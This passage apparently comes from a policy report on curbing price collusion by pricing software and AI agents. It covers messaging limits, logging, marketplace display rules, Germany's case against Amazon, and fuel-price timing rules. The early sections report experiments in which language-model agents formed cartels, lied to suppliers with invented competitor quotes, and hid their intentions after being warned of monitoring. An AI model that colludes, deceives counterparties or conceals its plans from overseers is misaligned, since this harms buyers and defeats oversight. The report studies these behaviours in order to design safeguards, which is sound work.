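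Some of this increase may not have been collusion. The chief executive rewarded a high price per trade rather than total profit, so even a seller acting alone had reason to hold out for a high price. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that possibility but did not test the same pressure without messages. A governor that examined only the messages could miss the cause, so it should also be able to see the instructions the firm gave its agent.

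### Six traders who could have stayed silent

In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds in a sealed-bid auction. They could send private messages to anyone willing to receive them. Their instructions were to maximise profit and did not mention coordination. The instructions also described each agent as an "execution algorithm" and left risk checks to another system, which may have discouraged the agents from considering the law.

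All 13 models formed price agreements in some games. Sellers proposed minimum prices, urged each other not to undercut, and took turns making the most profitable trades. OpenAI's o3 then read the records and scored the conduct for illegality on a scale of 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, with GPT-4o at 23 per cent, Claude Opus 4 at 36 per cent and DeepSeek R1 at 71 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

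The scores are weaker evidence than the quoted messages. The inquiry doesn't compare prices with and without the chat, so it doesn't show how much the agreements cost buyers. Some of the conduct that o3 condemned also looks like competition. When sellers could no longer message each other, a DeepSeek R1 seller asked a buyer to bid 50 against its own ask of 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut the other sellers. The pair may have bypassed the sealed bidding, but buyers want sellers to compete for them with lower prices. The judge gave this 10 out of 10, and a governor that fined firms based on such scores would punish price cuts.

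### Vending machines in 2026

More recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. In Arena, a multiplayer version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

For much of 2026, the results of these simulations agreed with those of the auctions. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with rival operators. Andon Labs' May 2026 post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. Claude Fable 5 then reversed that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations.

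Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but the agreements were fragile. Inc. Russia describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 itself broke 11 such truces across all its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products.

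By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) found no collusion among these three models, the newest, in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, so it had opportunities. All three still lied to suppliers, for instance by inventing lower quotes from competitors.

Four games are too few to conclude that the problem is over, particularly since the opponents changed between sets of games. Inc. Russia also notes that the models in the Opus 5 games knew they were in a simulation. The sequence does show that conduct can improve or worsen within months. One version of a model behaving well is therefore not enough reason for a governor to relax its limits on communication permanently.

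### What a closed channel costs

Agrawal and colleagues found some support for closing the channel between sellers, as their sellers traded more often and probably at lower prices without messages. But competitors have legitimate reasons to communicate. Addleshaw Goddard notes that British and EU law exempts some collaboration between competitors, including joint research, because it can benefit consumers. Firms may also need to exchange safety warnings and other information that lets their agents coordinate usefully.

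The vending machines show how closely trade and collusion can be connected. An operator that runs out of water could buy a case from its neighbour and serve customers who would otherwise go without. The two operators need to discuss the quantity and wholesale price to arrange this, but not their retail prices. Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. A ban on discussing retail prices with competitors would remove the condition on retail prices and still allow sales of stock, whereas closing the channel would prevent both.

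Closing the channels to buyers and suppliers too does much more damage, because customers can no longer ask for a refund or negotiate a bulk discount, and sellers cannot haggle with suppliers. A limit on message length still lets sellers collude while blocking useful messages, since five characters are enough for "wait" or a price but not for a useful product recall.

### Recording messages and announcing it

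A governor can instead leave the channel open and record the messages. None of these experiments tested recording by itself, so its effect on prices is unknown, but the record can be useful as evidence. After GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own agreement and Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. With the messages, an investigator could establish that Sol had proposed the price floor and undercut it first.

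A record can also protect a firm that does not want to join a cartel. Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under existing case law, a firm that receives sensitive information from a competitor may have to distance itself publicly to avoid liability. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the EU Court of Justice held that travel agencies whose shared booking software capped discounts could be liable if they knew about the cap and had not publicly distanced themselves from it. An AI agent that ignores a proposal, or rejects it only in its private reasoning, may therefore leave its firm exposed to liability. A firm could have its agent send a refusal and alert a person, and the log would prove that it had done so.

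The main drawback of keeping the messages is the risk to confidentiality. They may contain supplier terms, customer details or research plans, and a marketplace that also sells goods could use them against its own sellers. An independent custodian could hold the records and release only those relevant to a particular complaint or suspicious price movement. Someone would still have to interpret them. A "↓" proves little by itself, but if asks repeatedly fell together after that message, an investigator would have something to question the firms about. Addleshaw Goddard likens safeguards for agents to those for high-frequency trading, where rules already require logs and a way to shut the software down.

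Telling agents that someone is watching takes almost no effort and leaves firms free to bargain. Cautiously instructed agents charged lower prices after Garra's warning, even though the agents exchanged no messages. But a warned agent may hide its intentions better. One of Agrawal and colleagues' sellers planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Another decided, after the overseer stepped in, to send the shortest neutral message it could, and chose an emoji. In a real market, an agent that cautious might also withhold a safety warning or turn down a lawful sale of stock. Firms should still receive the notice, but it is a poor substitute for reading the record, especially when a firm is pressing its agent for higher prices.

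### Collusion that needs no channel

Sellers can collude tacitly through prices, which remain visible after a governor has closed the messaging channel. Sellers in the metals auction could still see every ask, and Agrawal and colleagues describe how a seller might lower its ask by one cent to signal that it wants to cooperate. The GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues studied had no messaging channel but still charged well above the competitive price.

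Messages may have mattered more in the metals auction because silent coordination is harder for five sellers than for two. If so, blocking messages would help buyers more in markets with many sellers than in markets with two, although the settings compared here also differed in their models and market rules.

Closing the channel between two sellers could make enforcement harder. If the agents would keep prices high even without messages, the governor loses evidence that could have proved a cartel and may be unable to punish the parallel pricing that remains.

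## Marketplace rules on which sellers buyers see

Rivals that can see each other's prices can collude without exchanging messages. To stop them, a governor has to make high prices less profitable. An online marketplace can do this through its choice of whose offers buyers see. According to PPC Land, the vast majority of purchases on Amazon's German site go through the Buy Box, the highlighted offer on a product page. A seller that loses this place loses most of its sales. A rule on who appears there is structural. Sellers can still charge what they like, but the marketplace directs buyers away from those that charge too much.

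### Showing only the cheapest seller

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines such rules in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. Under the simplest rule, price-directed prominence, the marketplace shows only the seller with the lowest price in each period and chooses at random if prices are equal. A seller that undercuts its rival in the test market therefore wins all of the rival's buyers, rather than some of them as it normally would. If the sellers set prices only once, they would undercut each other until the price was close to the unit cost of 1.

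The rule also has a cost for buyers, because the two products differ and some people prefer the one that the marketplace hides. By the consumer surplus formula for the test market, one seller charging p1 leaves buyers as well off as two sellers charging p when

e^((2 − p1)/0.25) = 2e^((2 − p)/0.25), which gives p1 = p − 0.25 × ln 2 ≈ p − 0.173

A single seller therefore has to be about 0.173 cheaper to make up for the lost choice:

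| Price when buyers see both sellers | Consumer surplus | Price at which one seller is just as good for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 71.5 | 1.30 |
| 1.73 | 48.2 | 1.56 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 32.7 | 1.75 |

If the sellers were charging the monopoly price, hiding one of them helps buyers once the price drops below 1.75. If they were already competing, the price has to fall below 1.30, or buyers end up worse off than without the rule. The price cut needed to offset the loss of a seller, 0.173, depends on how much the products differ. Hiding one seller of a book that others also sell removes almost no variety, so the rule suits booksellers of this kind better than sellers of handmade furniture.

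Patient sellers can get around the simple rule by charging the same high price and appearing to buyers equally often. When buyers see only one seller, the most profitable price is about 1.80. Two sellers sharing appearances equally at this price earn an average of 27.6 each per period, compared with 22.3 under ordinary competition. A seller that undercuts slightly earns about 55.2 once, but earns nothing afterwards if its rival retaliates by selling at cost. Undercutting is then unprofitable if the seller values next period's profit at 50 per cent or more of the same profit today. Without the rule, the threshold was roughly 40 per cent, so the rule makes collusion only a little harder. If the collusion survives, buyers who see one seller at 1.80 have a surplus of 29.1, less than the 32.7 they would have at the monopoly price with both products to choose from.

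### Rewarding a seller for an earlier price cut

The dynamic version of the rule also depends on past prices, so a seller that cuts its price can get more exposure in later periods. This weakens the threat of retaliation. As a simplified example, suppose a seller in the test market has won the place by cutting its price, and its rival must now be at least 0.30 cheaper to take it back. If the rival retaliates by selling at its cost of 1, the first seller can keep the place at just under 1.30 and earn about 28 per period. That is slightly more than the 27.6 it would earn by sharing the place at the collusive price, so the threat of a price war no longer deters it from cutting its price, however patient it is. Buyers would have a surplus of about 71.5, the same as with two sellers at the competitive price.

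Johnson and colleagues found that, in theory, rules that reward price cuts can greatly benefit buyers even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with learning sellers, both buyers and the marketplace could gain, but this might require rules that respond to past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules led to low prices by making it harder for the algorithms to take turns serving buyers and split the profits. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) tested both rules again with Q-learning sellers in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*. Both raised consumer surplus compared with showing buyers every seller, and the rule that responds to past behaviour raised it more.

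The unequal treatment is a drawback. In the illustration, a newcomer charging 1.05 would stay hidden behind an established seller charging 1.30, although the newcomer's offer is better for buyers. The newcomer could reasonably complain that the marketplace is punishing it for something that happened before it arrived. A marketplace that uses such a rule should publish how large the advantage is and how long it lasts, so that sellers know how to win the place.

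### Letting software learn the rule

People designed both of those rules, whereas Brero and colleagues trained a governing AI to choose which sellers to show. In this setup, which economists call a Stackelberg game, the marketplace (the leader) commits to a rule first and the sellers (the followers) adapt to it. The order matters because a rule may look good for a few periods and then fail once sellers have learned to exploit it.

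Each round of training has two phases. In the first, two Q-learning sellers set prices for 50,000 periods while the marketplace applies its current rule, and the governing AI receives no reward. In the second, the sellers stop learning and the governing AI receives a reward equal to consumer surplus in each of 30 periods. It then adjusts its rule, and the sellers start learning again. Training takes 50 million periods, or about 1,000 rounds.

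The governing AI sets a threshold price, and the marketplace shows buyers every seller who charges that price or less. Buyers can therefore still choose between two products if both are cheap enough. Brero and colleagues prove that when the threshold is just above the sellers' cost, there is only one equilibrium, in which both sellers charge no more than the threshold. A seller who charged more would be hidden from buyers, and one who charged only its cost would make no profit.

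In the simulations, the learned rules brought consumer surplus close to its maximum, which was slightly above 94 in a test market scaled to 100 buyers. Both sellers ended up visible and charged the lowest of the five prices available to them, about 1.24. A single seller at that price would have produced a surplus of only 77. When the marketplace and the sellers learned at the same time instead of in two phases, the results were no better than under Johnson and colleagues' dynamic rule.

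The governing AI also did well without access to the sellers' internal estimates, and when its reward was based on low prices and the number of visible sellers. A marketplace could therefore train such a rule without knowing exactly how buyers value the products. But training it on real sellers would be impractical. If they changed their prices every hour, testing just one rule over 50,000 periods would take almost six years. The simulated sellers were still choosing prices at random about 60 per cent of the time when their learning stopped. The researchers switched off this randomness for the scoring phase to save time, so the results may differ for sellers that have finished learning.

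A single threshold also fails if costs change. The rule learned for a unit cost of 1 gave buyers no surplus when the researchers raised the cost to 1.38 or 1.67, because any price low enough to be shown to buyers was unprofitable. A threshold that varied with the posted prices could avoid this, especially when the researchers had inserted random prices during training to prepare it for unfamiliar conditions. It then let buyers see higher-priced sellers when costs were high and still restrained collusion when costs were low.

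Success in this market doesn't show that a learning governor is generally safe. Brero and colleagues cite an earlier study by Abada and Lambin in which an AI regulator meant to reduce collusion in electricity markets left welfare lower than it was under collusion.

### When the marketplace does not know sellers' costs

The October 2026 version of *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost problem in the training. Both sellers have a unit cost of either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability. The sellers know which it is, but the marketplace sees only their prices and has to commit to one rule that works in both cases. The sellers choose from 15 prices between 1 and 2.1.

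In the simplest benchmark, the marketplace hides any seller whose price is above a fixed cap. The best cap was 1.55, the lowest available price that covers the high cost. A lower cap would leave buyers with nothing to buy half the time. But sellers also settled at 1.55 when the cost was low, which is above the competitive price of 1.473.

A second benchmark, the clipped-minimum rule, sets the threshold at the lower of the two posted prices, but never below 1.31 or above 1.55. If one seller charges 1.47 and the other 1.39, buyers see only the second. If both charge 1.31 or less, buyers see both, so neither seller can remove the other by undercutting further. If both charge more than 1.55, buyers see neither.

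The table gives consumer surplus scaled to 100 buyers. The first row is an estimate from the test market's formulas, assuming the two sellers compete normally and buyers can see both. The other rows come from the simulations.

| Rule | Cost of 1 | Cost of 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition, no display rule | 71.5 | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Fixed cap | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Clipped minimum | 82.8 | 64.3 | 73.6 |
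| Best rule from one random search | 51.4 | 41.3 | 46.4 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 training runs | 80.5 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Learned rules, median of 25 training runs | 84.3 | 64.3 | 74.3 |

The learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4 per cent on average. Their mean was below the clipped-minimum rule's, but their median was slightly above it because the results were uneven. Of the 25 training runs, 20 produced a rule that beat the fixed cap and five produced one that was clearly worse. Training the AI only once would therefore carry a considerable risk of getting a bad rule, so a marketplace would have to train several rules and test them on fresh simulated sellers.

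The best learned rules scored 75.5. One of them led low-cost sellers to 1.31 in all 25 tests, whereas the clipped-minimum rule did so in 20. The two rules differ only in which sellers they show when prices are unequal, which affects what sellers earn while experimenting. But the learned rule was trained on this same kind of seller, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether its advantage would hold with others. Language-model agents, for example, may respond to the wording of their instructions as well as to profit.

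For a real marketplace, the clipped-minimum rule seems the better choice. It does less than 2 points worse than the best learned rules, and the marketplace can explain it to sellers in two sentences. A seller that knows its rival's price can check in advance whether buyers will see a given price of its own. The marketplace would still need to simulate sellers to set the two limits, and to revise those limits when costs move outside the expected range.

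All these results measure only buyers' gains. When the cost is 1.5 and both sellers charge 1.55, each earns about 2.3 per period, compared with about 15 under ordinary competition. Even when the cost is 1, a price of 1.31 leaves each with 15.2 instead of 22.3. The rules therefore remove not only the profit from collusion but also some of the profit sellers would earn under ordinary competition. As with Garra's added competitor, sellers that also pay rent and wages might leave the market, and buyers would then lose the variety the rule was supposed to preserve.

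### What the marketplace gains

A marketplace has its own reasons to prefer some prices to others. Many charge a commission, a percentage of the value of each sale. In the test market, leaving aside the effect of the commission on sellers' costs, a commission of 10 per cent brings in the following amounts when both sellers are visible:

| Price | Value of sales | Commission | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
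| 1.31 | 127.3 | 12.7 | 86.7 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 138.9 | 13.9 | 71.5 |
| 1.73 | 147.9 | 14.8 | 48.2 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 140.5 | 14.1 | 32.7 |

The marketplace earns the most when sellers charge about 1.73, which is more than halfway to the monopoly price. If it used a display rule to lower the price to 1.31, buyers would gain 38.5 and the marketplace would lose 2.1. The marketplace would benefit overall only if the lower prices attracted at least 16 per cent more shoppers. This is plausible for a marketplace that competes with others for customers, but less so for one that most people already use. A fixed fee per sale would give the marketplace more reason to keep prices low, because buyers make more purchases when prices are low.

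The marketplace's interests diverge further from buyers' if it also sells products. It can design a display rule that favours its own offers, or set a threshold that its rivals can't meet without losing money. Sellers who depend on the marketplace for most of their revenue have little choice but to comply. A public authority can limit this danger by requiring the marketplace to apply the same published rule to its own products and to let an independent body review complaints. The authority can also forbid the marketplace from controlling prices, as the German competition authority has largely done with Amazon.

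### The proceedings against Amazon in Germany

Amazon's German site accounts for about 60 per cent of online retail sales of goods in Germany, according to the Bundeskartellamt's press release, *Bundeskartellamt untersagt Amazon die Anwendung von sogenannten Preiskontrollmechanismen* (2026). Independent sellers supply about 60 per cent of the goods sold on the site, and Amazon itself supplies the rest.

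The authority had restricted Amazon's influence on sellers' prices once before. Until 2013, Amazon's price parity clause prohibited sellers from offering their products more cheaply elsewhere online, including in their own shops. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Amazon* reports that Amazon dropped the clause after the authority opened a case.

The newer case concerns Amazon's automated price controls, one of which compares a seller's price with those of other online retailers. In its preliminary assessment of June 2025, the Bundeskartellamt objected that Amazon systematically matched the lowest price it found in other shops. A shop that expects Amazon to match a price cut immediately has less reason to make one, because it would win few customers. Price matching looks good for buyers on Amazon but could, as in tacit collusion, weaken competition outside it.

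When the authority prohibited the mechanisms in February 2026, its president, Andreas Mundt, said it did not object to Amazon's aim of offering low prices. He was concerned that Amazon could steer prices on the site as it wished and use them against retailers elsewhere. The decision still lets Amazon act against excessive prices, but Jones Day points out that the press release does not explain when a price counts as excessive. Sellers therefore still face some of the uncertainty that the authority had criticised in Amazon's own rules.

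Mundt suggested that Amazon could encourage lower prices by reducing the fees and commissions it charges sellers. This is a milder means than a display rule because sellers would keep control of their prices and stay visible to buyers. In the test market, however, lower fees work much better against high costs than against collusion, so they are a poor substitute for a display rule where pricing agents are colluding. If the marketplace lowered its fee by 0.10 per unit, competing sellers would reduce their price by about 0.09, but sellers charging the monopoly price would reduce theirs by less than 0.03 and keep the rest.

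The authority did not have to show that the sellers were colluding, or that Amazon had raised prices. It relied partly on Section 19a of the German competition act, which sets special rules for companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". Germany's highest civil court confirmed in April 2024 that Amazon is such a company (Bundesgerichtshof, *Federal Court of Justice confirms Amazon's paramount significance for competition across markets*, 2024). Amazon objects in a paper that the provision lets the authority prohibit conduct without proving that it affects market outcomes, and that this may discourage legitimate competition. The objection has some merit here, because an authority that bans a price cap should want to know how removing it will affect buyers. But the authority also found that Amazon had violated the ordinary German and European rules against abuse of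 dominance.

Besides prohibiting the practice, the authority ordered Amazon to surrender about €59 million in gains from it. Linklaters describes this as the first use of the authority's expanded power to recover such gains. Since a 2023 reform, the authority can use a legal presumption to calculate them, according to Business Panorama's *Bundeskartellamt geht gegen Preisvorgaben von Amazon vor*. The sum is a first instalment because the authority considered the violation ongoing.

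Amazon rejected the decision. Its head in Germany, Rocco Bräuniger, said it would make Amazon the only retailer in the country that had to highlight uncompetitive prices, according to news.at's *Deutsches Kartellamt schränkt Amazons Preisvorgaben ein*. This is the strongest argument for leaving Amazon some control, because buyers benefit when the most prominent offer is cheap and would be worse off if a marketplace could not consider price at all. But ranking offers by price is different from hiding an offer because it exceeds a secret cap, and Mundt objected to Amazon making lawful offers less visible because it disliked their prices.

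The threshold rules simulated by Brero and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues hide sellers above a certain price, so Amazon probably could not use them in Germany while the prohibition stands, even to counter collusion. Price-directed prominence has no fixed cap, but it hides every seller except the cheapest and might meet the same objection. A marketplace that sells nothing itself and publishes its rule would have a better case, since much of the authority's reasoning rests on the lack of transparency and on Amazon's double role as marketplace and seller.

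Amazon announced in February that it would appeal and keep running its store as usual, according to Business Panorama's *Kartellamt*. The Federal Court of Justice has scheduled a hearing for 26 January 2027, as Schebitz (2026) reports in *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*. In Japan, Amazon has relaxed its price rule for sellers after a review by the country's competition authority, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer*.

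## Fuel retailing and limits on how often prices may change

Display rules need a marketplace that controls what buyers see. Petrol stations don't sell through one, but several governments have limited how often stations may change their prices. This structural rule still lets each station choose its price. In theory, it could weaken collusion by delaying retaliation against a price cut, and it could also remove the advantage of repricing faster than rivals. Fuel retailing is a good place to look for these effects because stations sell nearly identical products and post their prices where every competitor can see them.

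### Pricing software at German stations

Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from stations' pricing. They tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of the changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

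Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station whose margins were about to rise anyway might have been more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office that subsidises the software influences adoption for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The method fails if head offices changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time.

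Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, according to Clark and Ershov (2023). Their article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarises the accepted version of the paper, which they wrote with others. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station had adopted, while MSI (2024), a marketing institute that hosted a talk by Ershov, gives 30 per cent. For a station with a margin of 8 cents per litre, the average increase would be 1.2 cents, and the increase where every station adopted would be about 2.4 to 3.2 cents.

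Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, as they should have if the software had only improved forecasts of demand. This suggests that the software weakened competition. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Such matching can deter price cuts, although the study cannot show whether the programs had learned to punish them. It also does not show whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

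### How a faster seller can raise both prices

Prices can also rise when one seller reacts faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers use technology that lets them change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. They showed in a model that these differences can raise prices even when firms compete.

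The test market illustrates the mechanism. Suppose firm 1 sets its price once per period, while firm 2's software sees that price and immediately picks its own most profitable response. If firm 1 cuts its price by 0.10, firm 2 follows with a cut of about 0.04, so firm 1 wins fewer buyers than it would from a rival that stood still. If firm 1 raises its price, firm 2 goes up a little too, and firm 1 loses fewer buyers. Both reactions make a higher price more attractive to firm 1:

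| Timing | Price, firm 1 | Price, firm 2 | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same moment | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Firm 2 responds immediately | 1.638 | 1.545 | 23.7 | 29.5 | 60.9 |

Buyers lose 10.6 per period, although neither firm threatens or punishes the other. Firm 1 also has little reason to buy equally fast software if that would only remove its rival's speed advantage, because its own profit would fall to 22.3. A rule that makes both firms set prices at the same time would give buyers the 10.6 back.

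Later work suggests the harm could be larger. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay model a firm that changes prices faster than its rival and can commit to a pricing rule for many periods. That firm can push prices up even if its rival considers only current profit, and buyers can end up worse off than under full collusion. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) conclude that antitrust law cannot solve a problem that arises without collusion, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices.

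In German markets with two or three stations, however, margins rose only where every station had the software. If a speed gap were the main cause, they should also have risen where one station had it and its neighbour did not. This suggests that margins rose because the programs reacted to each other, in which case equalising speed might do little to lower them.

Delaying retaliation enough to prevent collusion is also difficult. In the test market, the threat of a price war stops deterring a firm from undercutting once the firm values next period's profit at less than roughly 40 per cent of this period's. A firm that discounts future profit by 10 per cent a year would have to hold each price for about nine years to reach that threshold. Real managers may be less patient, but a one-day hold barely changes the calculation.

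### One increase a day in Austria and Germany

Austria has limited price increases at petrol stations since 2009 (tuenews, *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day*, 2026). Stations may raise prices only once a day but can cut them at any time. *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* (2021) compared Austria with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other markets that resembled Austria before the rule, and found that the rule reduced prices, especially for petrol. This conclusion assumes that prices in the mix moved as Austria's would have without the rule. Research has not settled whether such one-sided limits generally lower prices.

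Germany copied the Austrian model after the Iran war drove up fuel prices. Since 1 April 2026, stations may raise prices only at noon. Before that, they changed prices an average of 18 times a day, according to Bundeskartellamt figures cited in Polish Express' *Niemcy*. The number has since dropped to six or seven, and the government's first evaluation found that prices are steadier over the day but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*.

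Two studies of the rule's effect found that petrol became more expensive. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026), by the research institutes ZEW and DICE, compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule took effect. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, or up to €3 on a 50-litre tank, while margins on diesel did not change significantly. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different statistical method and found that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents, with no discernible effect on diesel.

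These estimates come from an oil crisis, so the rule's effect is hard to isolate. DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026) explains that petrol prices reacted to the conflict later than diesel prices, so part of the increase in petrol margins might have happened without the rule. The government also tightened antitrust law in the same package. DICE suggests that large chains raised their margins less than small ones because they feared scrutiny from the authorities. Still, neither evaluation found the lower petrol prices that the rule was meant to bring.

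The rule gives stations two reasons to charge more at noon. A station that cuts its price at three o'clock cannot reverse the cut until the next day, even if its rivals match it or its wholesale costs jump, so starting high is safer. Stations also no longer need to worry about losing customers by raising prices before their rivals do, because all of them can raise prices only at noon.

Drivers who can choose when to refuel may still benefit from predictable prices. The motoring association ADAC found that the price of E10 petrol jumped by just over 9 cents at noon in April and was lowest shortly before the next increase, as heise online's *ADAC* (2026) reports. But drivers who have to refuel in the afternoon pay more. By September, ADAC was calling for the rule to be abolished, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026).

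The noon rule is also a poor test of how a speed limit affects collusion, because stations retaliate by cutting prices, which they can still do immediately. A fast seller can also wait for a slower rival to set a high price at noon and then undercut it slightly, as firm 2 does in the example. Removing the speed gap requires limiting price cuts as well as increases.

### A fixed daily price in Perth

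Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme limits fuel stations to one price change a day. Each station must tell the government its price for the next day, which the government publishes, and then hold that price for 24 hours. No station can react faster than another, and stations cannot respond to a rival's price cut for at least a day.

Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, analysed 15 years of prices from every station in Perth, the state capital, where Byrne counts 472 stations for 1.7 million people. Pricing was comparatively competitive from 2001 to 2009. Over about three years, the leading firms then used price leadership and experiments to teach other firms to coordinate, without needing an agreement.

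BP led the market by testing large price increases on Thursdays and cuts of 2 cents per litre on the other days, and watching whether its competitors followed. The whole market adopted this weekly pattern from around 2010, and it remained stable for more than five years. The pattern worked as a focal point, a choice that people converge on because it stands out. Once everyone expects a cut of exactly 2 cents, a station that cuts by 4 is clearly departing from the pattern. Rahman (2016), an economist who discussed an early version of the study, summarised the result as an increase in margins of as much as 75 per cent.

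The Perth case shows that requiring stations to hold their prices for a day does not prevent tacit collusion. It does not show that the rule caused the collusion, since the market had been fairly competitive for years under the same rule. The rule may have made collusion costlier to start, because a station that raised its price alone had to keep the higher price all day. But BP could afford a few costly trial increases, and the published prices showed it clearly which stations had followed.

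Governments can accidentally create focal points for sellers. When Germany's government planned a cap on fuel prices, Bundeskartellamt president Andreas Mundt warned that sellers might align their prices with a cap that was too high instead of undercutting each other, according to *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026). The noon rule gives sellers a common time, though it doesn't set a common price.

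### When public prices help sellers

FuelWatch combines the daily hold with price transparency, and the two can work against each other. Transparency helps drivers find cheap fuel, and a station has more to gain from a price cut if many drivers will notice it, but its competitors also see the cut. Germany, France and Spain also require stations to disclose prices. Clark and Ershov say this disclosure gives pricing software training data and a perfect view of rivals' prices.

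Sellers can coordinate through the timing of public price changes. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes Australian research in which Coles and BP raised prices first and let smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, wait a few hours before following. The smaller retailers won extra customers during the delay in return for accepting the higher price. By contrast, a cartel in Quebec had needed up to 65 phone calls in a day to arrange its increases. A rule that makes every price take effect at the same time would block this use of delays, but sellers could still compensate each other over several days.

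Hiding all prices would protect buyers from coordination but leave them unable to compare stations. A governor could instead stop publishing prices before they take effect, so that firms cannot use the official list to announce increases in advance. It could also show drivers only the cheapest stations nearby, which would keep most of the benefit of comparison. Competitors could still see some prices under either change, since anyone can read a roadside sign. Separately, a governor could restrict which data pricing software may use.

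### What fuel prices say about language-model agents

Unlike simulations of language models, the German software study offers evidence that real buyers paid more after competing firms automated their prices. But the programs date from 2017, how they worked is not public, and they probably did not resemble an agent that reads instructions in ordinary words. In Perth, human managers coordinated the prices. The first data on the noon rule do not separate stations with pricing software from those without it, so a governor cannot use them to judge whether software made the rule less effective.

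The language-model experiments test equal speed more directly. In the test market, both agents set one price per period at the same moment, as a strict speed limit would require, and Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents still overcharged. Equal speed therefore does not guarantee competitive prices. The experiments did not test whether unequal speed would push these agents' prices higher, as Brown and MacKay's model suggests.

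A language model told that it may raise prices only at noon could infer that a high starting price is the safe choice, without the years of trial and error that Perth's retailers needed. This is speculation, but a governor could easily test it by adding the noon rule to the simulated market before imposing it on real sellers.

### The freedom to cut a price

A firm under the noon rule sets its own price level and can lower it at any time, but the ban on reversing a cut makes cutting riskier, so the rule discourages the price cuts that buyers want. A 24-hour hold is more restrictive. A station that finds its neighbour 3 cents cheaper in the morning has to keep its higher price until the next day, and its customers pay the difference or drive elsewhere. The same hold would do more damage to a bakery with unsold bread at closing time or a hotel with empty rooms for the night.

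The rule is also harder to comply with than it looks. By 11 May, 2,995 of 15,240 German stations had raised prices outside the permitted time, about 17,000 times in total, as Obremski reports in *Co piąta stacja benzynowa naruszyła przepisy. Niemcy nie dowierzają*. The independent stations' association blamed slow connections between tills, pumps and price signs rather than deliberate violations. If the association is right, many of these cases would be false positives. The Bundeskartellamt now detects deviations automatically and sends them to the state authorities, and fines can reach €100,000. Before fining a station, an authority should let it show that a delayed signal caused the apparent increase. About two thirds of the independent stations in an industry survey want the rule abolished, according to *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026).

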